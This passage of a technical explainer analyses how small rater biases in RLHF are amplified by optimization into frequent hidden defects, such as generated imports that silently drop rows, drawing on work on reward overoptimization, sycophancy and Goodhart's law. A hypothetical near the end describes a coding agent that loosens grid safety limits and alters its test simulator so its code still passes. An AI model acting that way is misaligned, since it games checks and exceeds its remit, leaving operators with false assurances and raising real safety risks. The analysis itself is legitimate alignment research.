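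These tools reduce the need to name a bias in advance, but someone still has to recognize it as one. Before they retrain the reward model, He and colleagues keep only the behaviours that appear unrelated to an answer's real quality. In the import example, such a tool might show that the reward model scores code higher when it doesn't list rejected rows. A reviewer could reasonably take this for a preference for concise code, which would be harmless in a throwaway script. To see it as a fault, the reviewer would have to know what happens to the missing customers.

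## How optimization turns a small reward gap into a frequent behaviour

The reward model in the import example scores Output A 0.04 higher than Output B because its raters gave later costs slightly too little weight. A policy trained against those scores might produce A slightly more often than before, or almost every time. The outcome depends mainly on the KL penalty strength λ and how often the base policy already produced A.

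### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under the base policy and π(y) its probability under the policy in training. The training objective, average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, is then the average over the policy's outputs of

r(y) − λ × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

An exact formula gives the policy that makes this average as large as possible:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

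The formula multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r(y)/λ), which is larger for outputs with higher scores. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, include a short proof. Since r(y) equals λ × ln(e^(r(y)/λ)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

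λ × ln Z − λ × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, the policy being trained, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence in the second term is smallest, which is when π equals π*.

Z cancels when we compare two outputs. If A scores d higher than B, then under the best policy

odds of A against B = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^(d/λ)

A reward gap of d multiplies the odds of A by e^(d/λ), so dividing λ by ten raises that multiplier to the tenth power.

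### From 51% to 98%

Suppose the base policy answers the employee's request with A half the time and with B the other half. The formula then gives these shares for A:

| λ | Raters with w = 0.8 (gap +0.04) | Raters with w = 1 (gap −0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 98% | about 2 in a billion |

The raters and the reward model are the same in every row. With λ = 1, the gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds of A by 1.04. With λ = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 1.5, and with λ = 0.01 by about 55.

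Raising the behaviour's frequency from 50% to 98% increases the average reward by only 0.019. The KL divergence of that change is 0.60, so with λ = 1 the penalty would far exceed the gain. With λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.006, so even this small gain outweighs it.

The same strong optimization would have almost eliminated A if the raters had counted the later cost in full. Optimization amplifies whichever ranking the reward model has learned, so it also amplifies the effect of a wrong ranking. Lowering w from 1 to 0.8 raises A's share by 6 percentage points at λ = 1, by 48 points at λ = 0.1 and by 98 points at λ = 0.01.

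Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for this effect that does not depend on the base policy. If a bias raises the reward gap by Δr, the odds under the best policy are e^(Δr/λ) times what they would be after training on unbiased labels. In the import example, Δr is 0.24, so the raters' discount makes the odds of A 1.3 times as high at λ = 1 and 11 times as high at λ = 0.1.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to dividing λ by ten. The table uses the Bradley-Terry scale, but developers often rescale scores before training (Razin, Wang et al., *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025), so a published λ of 0.01 may not correspond to the bottom row.

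### Preference collapse

With λ = 1 and an even base policy, the formula for A's share reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability, so the policy produces A exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a smaller λ, the policy's share is further from 50% than the raters' share.

Xiao and colleagues treat this as a problem of fairness between opinions. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a policy trained with no penalty always gives the majority's answer. With λ = 0.1 and a base policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives an answer preferred by 70% of people more than 99% of the time. They call the near-total loss of the less popular answer "preference collapse", and it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

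Collapse can also come from the base policy. If the base policy gives one of two answers 99% of the time and raters are almost evenly split, training with λ = 1 leaves the share at about 99%. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the base policy usually assigned one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. This matters less for a whole kind of output, which can be common even if each version of it is rare.

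Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a bonus for outputs to which the policy assigns low probability. The ideal version reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. In an experiment with Llama-2-7B, a practical version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. For the import, the ideal version would produce A 51% of the time. This would stop the exaggeration but keep the raters' error. A developer who knew the true costs would want much less of A.

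Xiao and colleagues also point out that real reward models are imperfect, and that a λ other than 1 may correct scores that are too large or too small. A small λ is therefore not always a mistake, even when the goal is to match people's preferences.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They observe that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at a λ of 0.001 the best policy has effectively a single solution. They regard the loss of variety as optimal under the objective developers have set, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

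*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) stresses that the best policy need not be less varied than human answers, since this depends on the reward, the base policy and the human answers used for comparison. The paper also separates the effect of the objective from errors in fitting and optimization. A developer who finds that a trained model swallows errors 60% of the time cannot tell from that figure alone whether the cause is the objective, the fitting or the optimization.

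Raters' preference for familiar text may be a real example of a bias that optimization exaggerates. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour it, finds this bias in preference datasets, and argues that it plays a central role in the loss of variety after training. This bias is unrelated to the discounting of later drawbacks, but the proposed route from raters to policy is the same for both.

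### When a whole kind of output becomes more frequent

A real assistant can write thousands of versions of the import. Some versions that swallow errors will score well and others badly, so a single reward gap between A and B doesn't describe the choice. Shapira and colleagues allow for this variation in three theorems, which they apply to agreement with a user's false belief but which work for any behaviour.

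Let g(y) be 1 if output y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 gives the change in the behaviour's frequency between the base policy and the best policy:

change = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than outputs without it. If p is the behaviour's frequency under the base policy, the change is also equal to

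p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the base policy's outputs with the behaviour, and M₀ is the average over those without it. The behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If all outputs with the behaviour share one score and all outputs without it share another, M₁/M₀ is the multiplier e^(d/λ).

Theorem 2 covers weak optimization. When λ is large compared with the rewards, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the change is approximately

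p × (1 − p) × (average reward gap) / λ

The average reward gap, which the raters' bias helps determine, therefore predicts the direction of the change under weak pressure. With an even base policy and a gap of 0.04, the approximation gives a rise of 1 point at λ = 1 and 10 points at λ = 0.1, in line with the table. At λ = 0.01 it gives a rise of 100 points, which is impossible starting from 50%.

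The theorem also applies to an average over many prompts. A behaviour can become more frequent overall even if the reward model penalizes it on most prompts, provided the gaps in its favour on the remaining prompts are large enough. The theorem guarantees this increase for some range of weak optimization pressure, but it doesn't establish how wide that range is.

Theorem 3 gives the equivalent result for best-of-n:

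change = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. An output at the median has a U of 0.5, and one near the top has a U close to 1. Raising U to the power n − 1 gives most of the weight to outputs near the top, and a larger n gives them even more.

Best-of-n returns the draft with the highest score, however small its lead. If a base policy writes error-swallowing and error-reporting imports equally often, and every swallowing import scores slightly above every reporting one, best-of-4 returns a swallowing import unless all four drafts report errors. It therefore returns one 94% of the time, whether the gap is 0.04 or 0.0004.

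The result is very different if the scores overlap. Suppose the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages differ by 0.04. Best-of-4 returns an error-swallowing import 51% of the time, and best-of-100 does so only 52.5% of the time. The drafts differ so much in other ways that error handling rarely decides which one is selected.

### Testing the direction of the change

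Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts what optimization does. They started from their reward scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The scores favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user asked whether the assistant was sure of its first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The rate was similar for public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

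The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap in average scores and applied best-of-n to answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3. As n increased, the selected answer agreed with the mistake more often where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. The average scores were therefore a good guide to the direction of the change, although Theorem 3 does not guarantee this, because best-of-n depends on the highest scores.

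The experiment used the same reward model's scores to sort the prompts and to select the answers, so it tests only the step from reward to behaviour.

Training gave a less clear result. A public Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning than before. However, Shapira and colleagues did not train this model against the reward models they had measured. Most of the reward gaps they measured also favoured correction, so simply counting the prompts that favoured each side would not have predicted the increase.

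Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop a behaviour from becoming more frequent. The developer subtracts λ × ln(M₁/M₀) from the score of every output that shows the behaviour. In the simple import example, this penalty is 0.04 at every λ, and it keeps A at 50%. Undoing the raters' error completely would take a penalty of 0.24. Either penalty requires a detector for swallowed errors that still works when the policy is optimized against it. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

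### Behaviours that start out rare or common

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy shows the behaviour half the time, and it approaches zero as the behaviour becomes very rare or almost universal. If the base policy writes A only 1% of the time and the reward gap is 0.04, A's share is still about 1% at λ = 1 and rises to only 1.5% at λ = 0.1, but it reaches 36% at λ = 0.01. A low starting rate therefore protects well against weak optimization pressure but much less against strong pressure. Under the formula, protection is complete only for an output that the base policy never produces.

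A behaviour that starts at 99% has little room to grow, and it can stay common even when feedback is accurate. With the true gap of −0.20 and λ = 0.1, A's share would fall only from 99% to 93%. Finding that a trained model usually swallows errors therefore does not by itself show that its raters underweighted later problems. The model may have learned to do this from existing code and kept doing it after optimization.

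### Uneven scores within each kind

Variation in the scores can also reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to the import. Suppose every import that swallows errors scores 0.04. Of the imports that report errors, 99% score 0 and 1% are exceptionally good and score 0.5. The error-swallowing imports have the higher average score, and if both kinds start out equally common, their share rises to 51% at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 their share falls to 38%, and at λ = 0.01 they practically disappear, because the policy has moved almost entirely to the few excellent imports that report errors.

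The reversal can also make the defect more common. In the earlier case where 5% of the error-swallowing imports are visibly broken, the swallowing imports score slightly lower on average than the error-reporting ones. At λ = 0.1, the swallowing imports' share still rises from 50% to about 88%, because optimization discards the broken ones and keeps the ones that look fine.

A developer who wants to predict the effect of strong optimization therefore needs to know the highest scores within each kind of output as well as the averages. The highest scores are harder to estimate because the outputs that earn them may appear only once in thousands of drafts.

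### Training that stops before the optimum

The formula describes a policy that has solved the training problem exactly. Language models have limited capacity, and developers stop training long before they could confirm that no better policy exists. In the import example, stopping early would leave A's share closer to 50% than it is in the table. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but note that the policy is still moving toward the same skewed target.

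Small gaps may be especially slow to take effect. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs that the policy usually produces. For the standard family of training algorithms, the time needed to change the policy's behaviour by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

If A and B were the only outputs, a gap of 0.04 would give a reward variance of 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for a gap of 1. The theorem's minimum training time is about 8.5 times longer for the smaller gap. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between reward variance and training speed. Developers can increase the variance by rescaling the rewards, but this also gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty.

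Other differences between outputs usually provide plenty of variance, so training proceeds quickly but mostly improves other things. Suppose again that the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To reach the optimum at λ = 0.01, the policy would have to raise its average score by about 100 standard deviations, more than any real set of outputs would allow. If training raises the average by three standard deviations, A's share is only 53% by the same formula.

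This is a serious weakness in the simple calculation, because the rise to 98% requires either a gap that is large compared with the other differences in score or a policy that has little else left to improve. But the bell-curve calculation assumes that the policy can improve every quality of an output equally easily. Leaving out error checks is a simple habit that works across many requests, and a model might learn it faster than qualities that vary from one request to the next. If so, A's share would rise above 53%.

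Imperfect training can also make a policy less varied than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones. Its experiments used simple language models that choose each token based only on the previous one and could not represent the ideal policy. Across eight random base models, strong optimization made almost every output valid but removed nearly all variety, even though these simple models could have come much closer to the ideal.

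Lambert reports that some recent recipes for tool-using models have no KL penalty toward a base policy. Without that penalty, the best policy always produces the output with the highest score, so the formula gives no intermediate result. How far such a model moves toward A depends on when its developers stop training and on what else the reward model favours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the same formula for rater stress, conclude that the size of the effect in real systems still has to be measured.

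## When a modest discount is enough, and how much harm it does

With a reward gap of 0.04 and a λ of 0.01, optimization raises the share of error-swallowing imports from 50% to 98%. How much this hurts users depends on how bad each import is. If raters give every later problem a weight of 0.8, the harm per import has a fairly low limit.

### The threshold

Compare a shortcut with a more careful version of the same output. Let g be the shortcut's immediate gain over the careful version, and h its extra deferred cost. A rater prefers the shortcut if g − w × h is above zero, which means that

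w < g / h

The threshold for the import is 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83. A shortcut is worse overall only if g is smaller than h, so a rater with a w of 0.8 chooses a harmful shortcut only when its immediate gain is between 80% and 100% of its later harm. The import falls in this narrow range because of the numbers invented for the example.

If the import's extra deferred cost were 2 instead of 1.2, the threshold would drop to 0.5. With a cost of 12, it would be 0.083, so raters would have to miss more than nine-tenths of the cost before they preferred Output A. A slight discount makes raters prefer a shortcut only when it is almost worth taking. These cases may be common in programming, where experienced people disagree about how thoroughly to check a script, but nobody seems to have counted them.

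### A limit on the loss

The same inequality limits the harm. Suppose A is the output with the highest rater's score and B is the output with the highest true value. Since A wins on the rater's score, g must be at least w × h. The user's loss from getting A instead of B is h − g, so

loss ≤ (1 − w) × h

For the import, the limit is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the actual loss is 0.2. A also cannot win if h is more than g/w, which gives a second limit:

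loss ≤ g × (1 − w) / w

The second version is useful when nobody knows the later cost, because it depends only on the immediate gain, which raters can see.

| Weight on deferred cost (w) | Largest possible loss per unit of immediate gain |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0 | no limit |

Both limits assume that the reward model reproduces the rater's score exactly and that w is the same for every deferred cost. They also hold on average for a policy that mixes many outputs. Under a KL penalty, the rater's average score for the best policy is at least as high as for the base policy, since otherwise staying at the base policy would be better. The best policy's average true value can therefore fall below the base policy's by at most (1 − w) times the rise in average deferred cost, and it can't fall if that cost doesn't rise.

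When A's share goes from 50% to 98%, the average deferred cost rises by 0.48 × 1.2, or about 0.58, and true value can fall by at most about 0.12. It actually falls by 0.48 × 0.2, or about 0.10. A behaviour can thus become almost universal while each case does little harm.

The total can still be large, because a widely used assistant could write 10,000 imports in a day, and a loss of 0.2 on each adds up to 2,000. The harm per import may also grow as silent imports become more common. A company with one silent import might notice the missing customers when it compares the database with another system. If the same assistant wrote the import for the other system too, both may lack the same customers. Suppose this doubles A's extra deferred harm to 2.4, while raters, who judge one import at a time, still subtract 0.96. Their effective w is then 0.4, and each import does a net harm of 1.4 instead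 of 0.2.

Optimization may also find outputs with very large later costs. With a w of 0.8, such an output is favored only if its immediate gain is almost as large as the cost. A shortcut with a later cost of 120 would have to look at least 96 better at first, and few pieces of code could look that much better. The danger is much greater if raters give some costs almost no weight.

### Visible quality and deferred cost together

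The calculation so far compares a shortcut with one alternative. Real outputs differ in many ways at once, and training might increase later harm while improving the output overall. A two-variable model with invented values shows when this happens.

Let v be an output's visible quality, meaning everything a rater can judge immediately, and let c be the harm the output causes later. Under the base policy, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is ρ, which is positive if better-looking outputs tend to cause more harm later. The constant k is how much one standard deviation of later harm matters relative to one of visible quality. The true value is v − kc, and the rater's score is v − wkc.

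Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimization changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with the reward, divided by λ. For bell curves, this is exact at every λ. The average deferred cost therefore changes by

(ρ − wk) / λ

and the average true value by

(1 − kρ(1 + w) + wk²) / λ

With ρ = 0.6, k = 2 and λ = 1, the changes are as follows.

| w | Change in average deferred cost | Change in average true value |
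|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | +2.04 |
| 0.25 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Training against the scores of raters with a w of 0.8 loses about a fifth of the possible improvement but still reduces deferred cost. Deferred cost starts to rise only when w drops below ρ/k, here 0.3, and true value starts to fall only when w drops below about 0.07. Between those two points, outputs cause more trouble later but are still better overall, so a rise in deferred cost does not prove harm. If k is smaller than ρ, deferred cost rises even when raters count it in full, because the extra quality outweighs it.

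Other values of k could give a worse result. The expression for true value is a quadratic in k, and it is negative for some k only if

ρ > 2√w / (1 + w)

At w = 0.8, true value falls only if the correlation between visible quality and deferred cost exceeds 0.99, which is almost perfect. At w = 0.25, the correlation has to exceed 0.80. At w = 0, the k² term disappears and any positive correlation ρ is enough if k is larger than 1/ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.2, true value falls when k is above 5.

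The import example fits this result. If A and B are the only possible outputs, the one that looks better always does more harm later, so ρ is 1. True value then falls only if k is between 1 and 1/w (1.25 here), and k is 1.2 for the import. Across thousands of varied outputs, a correlation that high is very unlikely. A developer could therefore train an assistant that is better overall but has learned to swallow errors.

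### What an average of 0.8 can hide

Both calculations depend on raters giving all later problems the same weight. Suppose there are five kinds of later problem: maintenance work, slow running, awkward upgrades, unclear documentation and silent loss of data. If raters count the first four in full and ignore the fifth, their average w is 0.8. As long as each output has all five in equal amounts, these raters make the same choices as raters who discount everything by a fifth.

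Optimization can change that mixture. The limit on the loss is now the sum of (1 − w) × h over the kinds of cost. Raters count four of these costs in full, so the limit equals the whole of the fifth. An import with an immediate gain of 0.04 and an extra data loss of 5 gets the same +0.04 as Output A, and at λ = 0.01 its share rises to the same 98%. But the user loses 4.96 each time instead of 0.2. The preference rates would be identical in the two cases, so a developer could not use the comparisons to tell them apart.

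Raters give some costs no weight at all, for reasons the next section covers, and a simulation shows what can happen as a result. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies in five environments on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true goal. In a pandemic simulator, the policy chose how strict a lockdown should be, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, training lowered the true reward from −12.26 to −29.57. With the best penalty they tried, training raised it to −10.24.

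In all five environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, but training without a penalty still made the true reward worse. This cannot happen in the bell-curve model, where the change in true value always has the same sign as that correlation. The model keeps the correlation the same however far the policy moves, but in real situations it may change. A high correlation under the base policy, such as the 0.99 between the rater's score and true value at ρ = 0.6, k = 2 and w = 0.8, therefore doesn't guarantee that training will improve true value.

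Another environment shows why. The proxy for good traffic flow was average speed, which correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked a motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

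Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much damage this can do. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the base policy. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours outputs the base policy almost never produces. With an r of 0.99, the policy can move far from the base policy before the guarantee fails, but the guarantee is of little use once the policy relies on something as rare as a blocked ramp.

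### Reward overoptimization

The decline that Laidlaw and colleagues observed resembles overoptimization, which is well studied in language models. In overoptimization, a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality the reward is supposed to measure falls. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human judgements at every step. They replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

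The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and γ are constants, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − γ × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − γ × ln d)

The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits results from methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

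Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's scores are no longer reliable, because random error alone doesn't explain it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the gold score. Each extra point of proxy score raises it on average by a fraction of a point, equal to the gold variance divided by the total variance.

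Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. Their model treats answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers relevant to any one prompt, they prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of (KL budget) and ln(1 + 2pM))

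The KL budget is the largest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows. Raising it far above ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Gains also grow slowly with more data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises its square root by about 41%.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern remained when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

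In both studies, the gold model is right by definition. The proxy makes errors because it has too few labels or too little capacity, and more of either brings it closer to the gold model. Raters who discount later harms cause a different error, because the reward model learns from preferences that are themselves wrong, and more labels don't correct this.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their set-up doesn't capture this gap between the labels and what people want. Shapira and colleagues, who study only the error that comes from raters, conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling.

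More comparison data can still help the user. In the two-variable model with a w of 0.8, nearly everything that raises the rater's score also raises true value, so a proxy that copies the raters more accurately also tracks true value better. But if overoptimization disappears when a developer adds comparisons, that shows only that the proxy's own errors are gone, and the developer still doesn't know what w is.

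The two errors can also look the same in a policy's behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that people favour longer answers, that the chosen answers in preference datasets are more often long, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length. A policy that writes too much might be exploiting a poor reward model or correctly following the raters' preference for long answers. More labels from the same raters would fix only the first problem.

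A KL penalty limits both errors because it limits how far the policy moves in any direction. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, which also used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward, training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, a small difference given the variation between runs.

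### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a penalty gives enough protection also depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example, while bell curves have light tails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the base policy have a heavy upper tail, some policy can reach any given average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand gains at least about 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013. Raising the chance of scores above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If rewards instead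 follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, that gain requires a KL divergence of 0.5.

If the extreme scores come from errors, these policies are no better than the base policy in true value, because they behave like it almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem true value stays at its starting level rather than falling. They also prove that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

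To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text strings found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both models are small and old by current standards.

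The raters' discount is unlikely to produce a heavy upper tail in the reward by itself. As long as w is above zero, an enormous later cost lowers the rater's score, however rare that cost is. The reward could have a heavy upper tail only if the immediate benefit had one, or if the reward model added extreme errors. This is why the limits on the loss hold for any distribution of costs.

However, the discount violates the independence assumption, because the error in the rater's score is (1 − w) × c, and c is also part of the true value. Raters therefore overrate the outputs with the largest later costs the most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the measure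 still pushes the goal up without limit, whatever the correlation between goal and error. In the table's example with a w of 0.8, the true value has a variance of 2.6 and the error a variance of 0.16, so the variance condition is easily met.

They also construct a case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the goal is low. Strong selection then drives the goal to its lowest possible value, a worse result than in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, where the goal returns to its starting point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an error that averages zero and has a small, fixed variance at every level of the goal, yet makes strong selection infinitely harmful. In that paper, safely selecting the top 1% can require a correlation of 0.99995 between the measure and the goal, which makes the 0.99 in the two-variable model less reassuring.

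These results matter most for later harm when w is zero. Later harm then has no effect on the score, and the total depends on how harm varies among the outputs that look best. If most suppressed errors do almost no harm but a few ruin a company's records, an average from a few hundred inspected imports could badly underestimate the loss.

### Large harm without heavy tails

Very bad results don't require extreme errors in the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. In its model, the danger comes from an agent that plans well enough to reach almost any outcome that scores highly on its reward.

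In one hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall immediately, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent taking random actions would be harmless, because its changes would almost never be accepted.

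The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues use this to derive a minimum amount of information about people's true preferences that a safe reward must contain. This minimum is the number of safe outcomes the reward must identify, multiplied by a quantity that grows with the number of bits needed to identify one of them. The reward must identify many safe outcomes because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable.

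Suppose the true reward must average at least 0.5, a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01, and the agent can bring about any given outcome in one environment out of a million. The learned reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true preferences. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that would take more than two million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement for a coding agent to be far higher.

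The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The researchers relax this by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the number of comparisons needed stays very large, but they still treat the groups as independent of each other. Real reward models generalize much more broadly, and they start from language models that already contain a lot of information about what people want. This may reduce the number of comparisons by a large factor.

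The limit on the loss doesn't contradict this theorem, because the two start from different assumptions. If w is 0.8 for every cost, the reward counts four-fifths of the cost of any blackout the agent might cause, so loosening the safety limits would score badly. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that leave out most of the ways things can go wrong. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends less on the average w than on whether any large cost has a w near zero.

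They also prove that weak optimization is useful even when the reward contains little information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". If the policies available at the start differ in true value, then for any amount of information above zero, some reward and some level of optimization pressure give a better result than the starting policy. Because weak optimization also limits what an agent can achieve, they suggest that designers keep revising the reward while the agent works. In the grid example, an engineer who noticed the loosened limits could give the risk of a blackout some weight in the reward before the agent loosened them further.

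## Why the pressure gathers on defects that raters cannot see

When nothing raters can see reveals a later problem, their foresight is zero and so is w, however patient and conscientious they are. General suspicion hardly helps, because a rater who thinks any import might lose records will mark down both outputs equally, and the deduction cancels out when the reward model learns from the comparison.

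Raters do penalize the defects they can see, so the same training can push visible and hidden defects in opposite directions.

### Counting visible and hidden defects

Suppose 30% of the imports that a base policy writes have a visible defect, such as a crash on the sample file, which lowers the reward by 1. Independently, 10% swallow an error. Raters can't see this defect, but it raises the reward by 0.2 because leaving out error handling makes the code shorter and easier to read. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.2 means raters choose the import with the swallowed error 55% of the time when nothing else differs.

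Since the defects are independent and their effects on the reward add up, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of each defect by a separate factor, e^(−1/λ) for the visible defect and e^(0.2/λ) for the hidden one. At λ = 0.2, these factors are about 0.007 and 2.7.

| λ | Visible defect | Hidden defect | Defects per 100 imports | Share of defects that are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
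| Base policy | 30% | 10% | 40 | 25% |
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 26 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 3.4% | 15% | 19 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 23% | 23 | 99% |
| 0.1 | about 0% | 45% | 45 | almost 100% |

The total falls at first because training removes visible defects faster than it adds hidden ones. It reaches its lowest point near λ = 0.4, then rises and passes its starting level at about λ = 0.11. A developer who tracks only crashes sees them disappear and has no sign that swallowed errors have become more than four times as common.

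The average loss can fall even when defects become more common, as they do between the base policy and λ = 0.1. If each hidden defect eventually causes the user a loss of 1, the same as a visible one, and the 0.2 counts as a real benefit, the average loss per import falls slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. If each hidden defect causes a loss of 5, the average rises from 0.78 to 2.16. The limit on the loss that holds for a w of 0.8 does not apply here, because w is zero for losses from hidden defects.

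### Qualities missing from the objective

The count assumes that the hidden defect brings a small visible advantage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive such an advantage from limited resources. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint limits how much of all of them the world can contain at once. An optimizer then pursues an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

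"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the state would not have been final.

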